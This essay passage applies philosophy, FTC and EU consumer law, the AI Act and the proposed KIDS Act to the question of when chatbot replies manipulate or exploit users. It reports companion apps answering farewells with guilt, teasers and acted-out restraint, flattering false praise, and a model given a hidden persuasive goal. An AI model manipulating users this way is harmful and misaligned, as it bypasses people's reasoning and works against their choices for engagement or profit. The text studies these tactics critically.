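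More than tripling the rate of cues had surprisingly little effect. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the instructed model was better at strengthening beliefs, but not at flipping them or getting people to stake their bonus. In health, the uninstructed model strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. Beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or sowed doubt about people's surroundings.

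These last results are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. The cards are also an imperfect control, because talking to a model differs from reading cards in many ways besides manipulation. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, so the study compares more cues with fewer and can't show what effect hiding the goal had. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure.

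Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm done by the process, which happens whenever an assistant tries to subvert someone's reasoning, from harm done by the outcome. The number of manipulative cues was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect manipulation by its success. An auditor therefore has to measure both process and outcome. Someone counting fear appeals also has to decide whether to include an accurate warning to a smoker.

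### Is the appeal accurate and relevant?

In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues define manipulation as trying to change what people believe or do "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". To apply this definition while writing, an assistant needs to know which means are illegitimate. The means they allow include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments and "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant". They rule out techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases".

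The test of accuracy and relevance is close to Noggle's account, and it doesn't require knowing the assistant's motives. The assistant can ask whether what it presents is true, whether the emotion it evokes is about as strong as the facts warrant, and whether that emotion is relevant to the decision. The warning about smoking would pass this test for a heavy smoker but fail it for someone who smoked one cigarette years ago.

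True statements can easily be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. The crashes happened and are relevant to whether flying is safe, but hearing about them produces far more fear than the risk warrants. Askell and colleagues cover this under deception, where they rule out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If a drug kills one patient in 100,000, a harrowing account of one death should include that figure, though readers may still remember only the death.

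Sometimes two ways of describing something are both accurate and relevant. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon can give both numbers but has to say one of them first. The test doesn't settle which should come first, and an assistant should probably give both without choosing the order that gets the most agreement.

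The pep talk passes for a different reason. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know aren't a direct expression of the speaker's views. The praise here is performative, so the assistant was honest, but the praise may still affect the candidate's judgement. Cheng's participants were influenced by a reply's endorsement even when they knew it came from an AI, and people who know that praise is performative might still be somewhat influenced by it.

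The sales argument also passes, since lower emissions are a real reason to take the train. To catch it, the assistant needs to test why it chose the argument.

### Would the assistant be willing to say what it is doing?

Askell and colleagues call it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone "in ways that Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or expects the person to "be upset about" it on finding out. An assistant could apply this test by drafting the disclosure and imagining the user reading it. For A, the disclosure might be "I started with your good image so that the criticism would be easier to take", which few people would mind. For C, it would be "I mentioned the ending so that you'd come back tomorrow", which more people would probably mind.

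The sales argument becomes "I brought up carbon because customers like you tend to book when I do", which would annoy many customers. They would probably not be annoyed by "I brought up carbon because you told me you were trying to cut your emissions", although the argument is the same. Unlike the test of accuracy and relevance, this test can therefore distinguish tailoring an argument to someone's values from using whatever works on them.

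The counterexamples to the hidden-influence account also count against this test. The father thinks it is appropriate for his daughter to feel guilty and would readily say so. She may well be upset, but not because she has found anything out. Adams made no secret of his intentions. A companion chatbot could pass the first half of the test in the same way, by telling a user who wants to leave that it is trying to make them feel bad about going.

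Training can also change what a model is comfortable disclosing. A developer who rewards engagement may end up with a model that cheerfully explains that it uses teasers to keep the conversation fun. Users change too. After two weeks of B, they might not be upset to learn that the assistant was being generous, and might ask it to continue.

The test can also flag acceptable behavior. A patient with a frightening diagnosis may not want to hear the odds yet, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to find out gently how much such a person wants to know. This approach is considerate, but announcing "I'm holding back the survival figures until I can tell whether you want them" could upset the patient and defeat the purpose. Planning a surprise party also fails the test, because disclosing the plan would spoil the surprise. The constitution calls the test a heuristic, and it works better as a reason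 to recheck a draft than as a rule for rejecting one.

The assistant also has to know how it is influencing the person, which is a harder problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that even designers don't fully understand how their models behave, and a model may be no better at explaining itself. If training made teasers more common because they brought users back, the assistant might describe them as friendliness, feel no discomfort with that description, and send the reply.

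## Tests from advertising law: deception, unfairness and undue influence

Advertisers may use music, jokes and attractive actors to make people want things, but the law forbids a handful of other methods. Regulators rarely know what a seller was thinking, and they mostly don't need to, because the law identifies these methods largely by their likely effect on customers. This makes advertising law a promising source of criteria for an assistant that can't reliably explain its own motives. On the simplest test, an output is exploitative if it would count as deceptive or unfair when a business did the same to a customer.

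### Deception

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) gives deception three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product.

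The FTC doesn't have to show that an ad fooled anyone. It judges the impression the whole ad makes, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But sellers aren't liable for every misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When sellers target a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would read the ad. Terminally ill people may be more susceptible to an exaggerated claim about a cure, while doctors reading a drug ad know more than most people.

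Reply C, the accurate assessment followed by a teaser about the ending, resembles a practice the FTC calls bait and switch, in which a shop advertises a cheap television it doesn't intend to sell in order to bring people in. If the assistant has nothing more to say about the ending, its teaser is the same kind of offer. The teaser is probably also material, since it affects whether the user opens the app tomorrow. If the assistant does have something to say, the offer is genuine and passes the deception test. Comparing the cue with the benefit separated the cases in a similar way, but the deception test requires no theory of curiosity.

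### Puffery, and who is speaking

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. It also tends to leave alone claims about taste or smell, and honest opinions whose source and limits people understand. But when one company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, the FTC disagreed, because the company's other wild claims made customers more likely to believe the antenna was superior.

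An opinion loses its protection if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. The word "brilliant" can therefore be harmless on the back of a novel but do harm when an editor says it to a writer who asked for an assessment.

A little probability shows the difference. Let t be the factor by which someone's praise really multiplies the odds that a story is good, and k the factor that the listener assumes. For a listener who starts at even odds, the error in their final belief is

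k/(1 + k) − t/(1 + t).

A publisher, a friend and an assistant could all give praise in identical words. The publisher praises every book on its list, so t = 1. Readers know this, so k = 1 and the error is zero. The friend in the earlier example, whose praise tripled the odds, has t = 3. If the writer knows this, k = 3 and the error is again zero. If the assistant praises everything but the user trusts it like the friend, then t = 1 and k = 3, and the error is 3/4 − 1/2, or 25 percentage points.

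An assistant falls between the publisher and the friend. Its developer is selling something, and flattery helps to sell it, but the user asked for an opinion and thinks they got one. It is unclear whether a language model honestly holds any opinion, but a workable substitute for answering that question is to give the same model the same story and say that a stranger wrote it. If the model then calls the story weak, "brilliant" was not its assessment in any useful sense.

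The FTC looks closely before bringing deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products that people can easily evaluate, because a seller who lies about them will normally lose customers. That reasoning doesn't apply to flattery. People who got the endorsing model in Cheng's experiment said they were more likely to return, so companies may well keep more customers with the misleading version.

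### Unfairness, applied to B and C

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. By the FTC's own account, it misused its power over unfair practices in the 1970s to pursue its own view of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The agency narrowed the test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote the principles into law in 1994. Under the statement, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

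The FTC's examples are mostly crude. Servicemen from one heating company took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy services or parts. At a dance studio, teams of salesmen wouldn't let people leave the room until they signed a contract. The FTC also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as promoting fake cures to cancer patients. It admits that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and says it acts only against practices close to coercion that cause significant injury.

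Consider first reply B, which calls a mediocre story brilliant.

**Is the injury substantial?** Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count, so one evening of false praise falls far short. But a small harm to many people can be enough, so an unfairness claim fits the developer's policy better than a single reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million users get B and one in 500 spends $300 on a vanity publisher as a result. The loss is 1,000,000 × 0.002 × $300 = $600,000.

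**Could users have avoided it?** They could have shown the story to someone else. The FTC points out that almost any injury can be avoided somehow, for instance by hiring experts to test every product, but that such precautions may be too expensive to be practical. Asking a friend takes little effort, but a user who trusts the assistant has no particular reason to check. B therefore probably meets this part of the test for unfairness.

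**Do the benefits outweigh the harm?** People enjoy reply B, but they also enjoy reply A, which is honest and kind, so the benefit to weigh is the extra pleasure B gives. The policy is unfair unless that extra pleasure is worth more than 60 cents per user. At 20 cents, for example, the total benefit is $200,000, which is too little. Nobody knows the right figure, and it isn't obvious that pleasure in a false belief should count at all.

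For C, the injury is mostly lost sleep. Losing a night or two of sleep is trivial, but the harm would be substantial if a policy of teasers caused 2,000 extra cases of compulsive use among a million users, as in the earlier invented example. The benefit is easier to judge than B's. An empty teaser offers almost nothing beyond a moment of suspense, and if a teaser promises something real, the assistant could have included it as the last line of tonight's reply.

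C is hard to call unfair because the user can avoid the harm by closing the app. The FTC normally relies on customers to walk away, and intervenes when a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice. A teaser is only a weak obstacle, in that the user has to return to find out whether it was worth returning for. For most users, C is probably not unfair, though the case for unfairness is stronger if the user has told the assistant that they keep trying to stop and failing.

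Of the two American tests, deception is the better charge against an empty teaser, and flattery can be challenged under either. Reply D, which is accurate and lively, passes both unless its harm to a few users outweighs its benefit to everyone else. The FTC's commissioners have disagreed about how to weigh such harms and benefits. In a 2014 case, Apple had let people keep buying things in apps for 15 minutes after entering a password, and children ran up bills. The majority thought this was unfair, but a dissenting commissioner thought the convenience to most customers outweighed the losses to a small share of them.

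### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

The EU's main law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision about a transaction they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that regulators need only show that a practice is likely to do this.

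The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive interprets "decision about a transaction" broadly enough to include a decision to keep using a service, which would cover what C is trying to bring about.

The directive treats misleading and aggressive practices separately. Aggressive practices work by harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on the consumer, with or without the threat of force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Relevant factors include timing, persistence and the exploitation of a misfortune that the trader knows about. An assistant that knows a user is grieving and uses this to sell a subscription at 1 a.m. would be a plausible case. The teaser in C meets the timing factor but puts little pressure on the user.

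The test assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the test uses the average member of that group instead. The directive also allows puffery, the common practice of making exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally.

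This scheme works less well when messages are personalised. A line of flattery that would mislead only one reader in 20 wouldn't mislead the average consumer who saw it on a billboard. But an assistant that has talked to each user for months could learn which 5% to use it on, and then it would mislead nearly everyone who saw it. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that the average consumer may be an unhelpful benchmark when an AI system writes highly personalised messages designed to manipulate one person. A better benchmark might be the average person the assistant would choose to send that message to.

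### Subliminal advertising

Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Such techniques use messages too brief or faint for people to notice.

The evidence that subliminal advertisements sell anything is weak. Public alarm began in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary announced that flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" at a cinema audience had raised sales. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus found in the laboratory that flashing the name of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty, which doesn't show that such messages can make people buy what they don't want.

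The ban is still easy to defend, since a hidden flash gives nobody a reason to buy anything and advertisers lose little without it. But it restricts almost nothing a text assistant does, because the assistant's words are all visible on the screen.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act extends the idea beyond advertising. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Each ban applies only if all its elements are present. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* appeared in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

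Both bans apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use, and they cover the companies that supply these systems as well as those that deploy them. Providers of general-purpose chatbots are expected to build in safeguards before release. Research and testing before release are exempt, and the European Commission accepts that developers may then experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product.

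**Point (a) requires a forbidden technique.** Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the guidelines require no human intent to deceive, despite the word "purposefully". So a teaser that emerged from training could qualify. A technique can also qualify if the person is aware of it but can't resist it. A chatbot's accidental error doesn't qualify, as long as the company has warned users that the chatbot can make things up.

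**Point (b) requires a listed vulnerability**, which must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory loans. Loneliness, grief and a liking for praise aren't on the list, but point (a) can still protect people with these vulnerabilities if the system uses a forbidden technique on them.

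**Material distortion** requires that the technique aim to distort behaviour or have that effect. The Commission bases its reading of this element on consumer law. The wording of point (a), as reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, is "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which is nearly the same as the directive's.

The distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission considers the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Harm that builds up can also count. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm.

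A single teaser almost certainly fails this last element. A policy of using teasers might satisfy it if the policy foreseeably kept some users awake at night for months. Flattery would have to lead to a similarly bad outcome, such as a user stopping medication because the assistant called the idea wise.

The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which, in the passage DLA Piper quotes, "appeals to reason and emotions, but explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". The vivid, accurate warning to the smoker would pass if the assistant is open about its purpose. The rail company's assistant mentions carbon only because customers like this one tend to book afterwards, and it doesn't explain its objectives, so it doesn't meet the description. The Act still doesn't ban it, because a customer who takes the train instead of the plane suffers no significant harm. A great deal of influence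 is likewise neither clearly legitimate nor prohibited.

Other EU law still applies there. The European Commission stresses that respecting the AI Act's bans is not enough to comply with consumer or data protection rules.

Amendments in 2026 have since added to Article 5 a ban on systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, with harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities still the first two. A company that breaks any of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. The Commission also has powers to inspect AI models and restrict access to them, which started in August according to *The EU can now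 inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but these belong to a separate part of the Act. The manipulation bans don't seem to have produced a well-known case yet, so it is hard to say how high the threshold of significant harm will be.

### Advertising inside assistants

Companies have begun to sell access to these conversations. In 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products within ChatGPT, and in 2026 it began testing ads there. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compiled what the main companies said they were doing as of May:

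| Service | Commercial content |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | labelled ads below replies for some users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan |
| Microsoft Copilot | ads below the reply, triggered using the whole conversation and introduced by a separate "ad voice" |
| Google AI Overviews | ads above, below and in some markets within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | shopping features; conversations may shape the ads people see elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
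| Perplexity | product listings and checkout; advertisers can't pay to appear |
| Claude | no ads or unsolicited product placements |

OpenAI has changed its advertising quickly since then. In June it replaced the label "Sponsored" with "Ad" (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps*, 2026). By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). In September it announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad starts a conversation with an agent that a business pays for (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Display ads followed in October (Bonifacic, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

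The law already requires some labelling. The FTC (2016) applies its deception test to ads that resemble other content, so an ad is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about being an ad and this is likely to affect what they do. The EU's unfair practices directive similarly treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to change a consumer's decision. The AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated output can't replace these rules, because the mark shows that a machine wrote something, not that anyone paid for it. A labelled box under a reply can meet the FTC and EU rules fairly easily.

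Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented service that sells insertions into a chatbot's generated text, but researchers have designed auctions for selling them. In the experiments Qiu and Mei review, users often failed to notice ads placed in a chatbot's answers and sometimes rated those answers at least as helpful as ad-free ones, so their ratings, as with flattery, don't reveal the problem.

It gets worse when the sponsor buys something subtler than a mention. Qiu and Mei distinguish paying for a product to appear, for a favourable framing of a whole category, for steering what the user does next, and for shaping preferences over the long term. They measure commercial influence as

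P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

where x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the commercial intervention. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends x, or the user selects it, with the intervention in place, and the second is the chance without it.

Suppose the user with the short story asks how to improve it. Without the deal, the assistant would recommend a certain paid editing service in 5% of such conversations. With the deal, it does so in 12%. The deal therefore adds 7 percentage points and causes about 58% of the recommendations (7 out of 12), but nobody can tell which ones. Labelling all of them as ads would be the safe course, though it would overstate the sponsor's role in the other 42%. An auditor with access to both versions of the assistant could easily measure the 7-point difference, but the user, who sees only one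 conversation, cannot.

Conversation also removes the signs that tell people how sceptical to be. Readers discount a billboard because they can see it is an advertisement. In a chat, the critique of the middle of the story and, a click later, the pitch for the editing service appear in the same box. If a Sponsored Agent for that service then calls the story full of promise, this is a seller's puffery, but the user has spent half an hour taking the assistant's opinions seriously and may not adjust at once. In the terms used above, k would then stay near 3 although t has dropped to 1. The label on the ad they clicked is accurate, but an experiment could measure whether it changes how they weigh each later sentence.

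In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues for a structural separation between commercial and non-commercial contexts. He would also prohibit undisclosed promotion within emotional or relational exchanges, because it collapses the boundary between a market transaction and intimacy. Existing deception law probably covers most undisclosed promotion, but the separation would also address promotion that is disclosed. For example, a companion might comfort someone after a break-up and then recommend a dating service, properly labelled as paid promotion. The person would know who is paying, but the companion would still be using what they said while upset.

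## Dark patterns and addictive design

A companion app that has comforted someone after a break-up can exploit them without selling them anything, by making it hard to leave. Regulators treat this as a design problem, and many of their rules concern dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. These rules and some experiments on how chatbots respond to goodbyes support a narrow but usable criterion: an output is exploitative if it works against a user's stated intention to stop.

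### What counts as a dark pattern

The FTC's 2022 staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* describes dark patterns as design practices that trick or manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that may cause harm. Some create a false belief, for example by putting a countdown timer on an offer that never ends. Others hide fees until the last page, sign people up for charges they didn't agree to, or steer them into giving away personal data.

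The EU's nearest equivalent is Article 25 of its 2022 law on online services, the Digital Services Act. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 25 doesn't require significant harm. The European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, such as giving some choices more prominence than others, or making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up.

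A design can wrong users in three ways, and each needs different evidence. One is to mislead their choice by giving them a false belief about what is on offer, as the countdown timer does. Accurate information would correct that belief.

A design can also make it hard to leave. The FTC accused Amazon of making customers go through four pages and six clicks to cancel Prime. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, which also included allegations that it signed people up without their consent. More information wouldn't have helped the customers trying to cancel, because they had already decided. An investigator can show the obstruction just by comparing the effort of leaving with the effort of joining.

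A design can foster compulsive use without deceiving users or putting obstacles in their way. Users of an endless video feed aren't misled and can close it at any moment, yet some find they can't stop watching. Showing that a design has this effect requires evidence about how people use the product over weeks or months.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

The best evidence on chatbots making it harder to leave a conversation comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots rather than just closing the app. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest conversations.

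The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none.

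The paper's abstract wrongly summarises this as 37% of "1,200 real farewells". No human user was trying to leave, although the apps were real. The 37% is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the team had built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell, received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

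| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Acts out physically stopping the user | 13.4% | 1.59 |
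| Ignores the farewell | 3.2% | not tested |
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," which is almost identical to the teaser in reply C. The abstract gives the increase in activity as up to 14 times, although the averages in the table give nearly 16 (3.60/0.23). Both figures make the effect sound larger than it was, because people write almost nothing after an ordinary goodbye. The teaser produced about three more messages and kept people for another 82 seconds.

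Participants also hadn't decided to leave. They said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who are being paid for a study may feel they should see what happens next. However, De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants responded to a manipulative reply, and found that 75.4% of those participants restated that they were leaving. Many were also polite, including one who assured the chatbot, after its repeated pleas, that it had been more than enough.

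People stayed partly out of curiosity or anger, not because they were enjoying themselves more. After the conversation, participants rated their anger, guilt, curiosity and expected enjoyment of continuing. Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that every tactic produced, often short complaints or corrections. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of it. This kind of analysis is weak on its own because the researchers didn't control how people felt, but a second experiment supports it. Among 1,160 people who got either the teaser or a plain goodbye, the teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. The teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

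Market pressure would probably not eliminate the teaser, the tactic that works best, because it doesn't seem to drive users away. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Acting out physical restraint raised this rating from 46 to 74, and claiming to need the user raised it to 70. The teaser had no significant effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

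The study can't establish whether anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues describe the apps as actively exploiting farewells, and the apps earn more when people stay. But on several apps, the researchers talked to whichever popular characters appeared on the screen, and users create many of these characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye even if the company didn't design it to. The apps also used the teaser less than half as often as the much less effective complaint about leaving too soon, which would be surprising if companies had tuned the goodbyes to keep people talking.

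### A stated intention to stop

The study supports a criterion that doesn't depend on who designed what. Once a user has said they are stopping, the assistant shouldn't work against it. Let m be the number of messages the user sends after saying so. For a reply o and a plain goodbye o₀, the pull of the reply is

E(m | o) − E(m | o₀),

where E is the average over many users. In the first experiment, the pull was 3.60 − 0.23 = 3.37 messages for the teaser and 0.70 for the claim to need the user.

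A reply that keeps a user in the conversation isn't necessarily exploitative. Suppose a programmer writes "thanks, running it now, bye" and the assistant has just noticed that the script will delete the wrong folder. The assistant should say so, even though the programmer will probably stay. The warning gives the programmer the whole reason at once, so they can decide whether to go. A reply that says only "wait, there's something you should know about that script" is about as likely to make them stay, but it is much worse because it withholds the reason. Once a user has said they intend to stop, a reply should keep them only by giving them a reason, in full, in that same reply.

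Under this rule, C could end with "One last thing: the ending needs a hint earlier on. Good night."

Some goodbyes call for more than this. If a user has been talking about suicide, "goodbye" may not mean that they are going to sleep, and the assistant should try to keep them talking and get them help. If a user asked the assistant an hour ago not to let them stop until they finish their tax return, reminding them of that hardly works against them, because they have said they want to finish as well as to leave. A user who says good night and then asks another question has changed their mind, so the assistant can simply answer.

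This criterion is easier to use than those from addiction science or the philosophy of manipulation. The assistant can see when a user says goodbye, a trainer can compare two replies to that goodbye, and an auditor can repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test in an afternoon.

The criterion covers very little. Most conversations in the data contained no farewell. Reply B, which calls the story brilliant, passes if it ends with a good night. So does reply D, which is accurate and lively and brings the user back every evening. But long conversations contain more farewells, so the criterion applies most often to the most involved users.

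### From single choices to addictive design

Law on dark patterns first dealt with single choices, such as whether to buy, subscribe or share data. An endless feed doesn't fit that approach, because the user never reaches a point of choice that the design could distort.

Existing EU law covers the problem only in part. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. The directive applies to decisions about transactions. The European Commission counts a decision to keep using a service as one, but the law firm Osborne Clarke argues that merely urging people to stay online longer than they meant to doesn't normally affect such a decision. Article 25 also binds only online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store what users provide and spread it to the public, so a private conversation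 with an assistant probably falls outside that definition. Nor has the ban ensured compliance. EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) reports an investigation by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, which found that Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and three large shopping and travel sites were still steering users to their detriment.

In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can come from a platform's design as well as its content, as the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push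 notifications and the system that recommends videos. The Commission objected to the combined effect of these features, though none of them misleads anyone. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it.

American juries considered similar arguments in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers concentrated on design because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict concerned one person, so it doesn't establish that the same features are addictive for people in general. In the same week, a New Mexico jury found against Meta on a much more traditional ground, that it had misled people about how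 safe its apps were for children.

In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, ruled in a case against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, over the death of a 14-year-old. She decided at an early stage that claims about the product's design could go ahead, but did not decide whether they were true. Telos' *Protecting children’s minds*, an opinion piece, overstates her ruling by presenting it as classing the chatbot's outputs as a defective product.

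The EU also plans a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, to update consumer protection for online services. In May 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen linked it to action against addictive design, according to Reuters' *EU targets social media ‘addictive design’ with new child protection rules* (2026). The proposal has been delayed. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* gave its date as the third quarter of 2026, Telos gave the fourth, and Galissaire still described it as forthcoming on 24 September. In April 2026 Goutbeek (2026), of the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, argued that existing EU rules were insufficient for AI companions and that the new law should address them. Five months later the Commission proposed rules on companions in a separate law, which would protect only children.

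### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, wrote that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. On 17 September the European Commission proposed one as part of the EU KIDS Act, a regulation to protect children online. The Commission took feedback on the proposal until 26 November, according to its page *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. The proposal isn't law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text.

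For social media, Article 9 of the proposal forbids designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and schemes that take away benefits from users who don't return regularly. Because a design only has to be likely to have this effect, a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the company intended.

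Article 14 covers chatbots that minors can use, both companions and general ones such as ChatGPT. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, summarises the article's main duties. Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. Providers must assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though small companies are exempt from the monitoring. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot may not switch it on automatically or encourage minors to use it.

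The chatbot rules are looser than the social media rules for children under 13, who generally couldn't have a social media account but could use a chatbot if a parent enabled and controlled it. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions whether evidence supports this difference. In a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds in June, 59% of those who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. She warns against interpreting this as addiction, and the two groups of users may differ in many ways. Parents also underestimated how much their younger children used AI, which makes parental control an unreliable safeguard. The Parliament may want stricter rules, since in November 2025 it called for a minimum age of 16 for companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents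 consent (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

The farewell study suggests a gap in Article 14's wording. An app that tells a 15-year-old "I exist solely for you" is simulating a relationship as the article describes. A teaser such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" hardly simulates one, yet it kept people chatting much longer. Article 9 would cover a notification that served the same purpose on a social network. The KIDS Act also requires measures against addictive design in chatbots, which a regulator might apply to the teaser, but the phrase about emotional dependencies is a poor fit for a tactic that works through curiosity.

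### California and China

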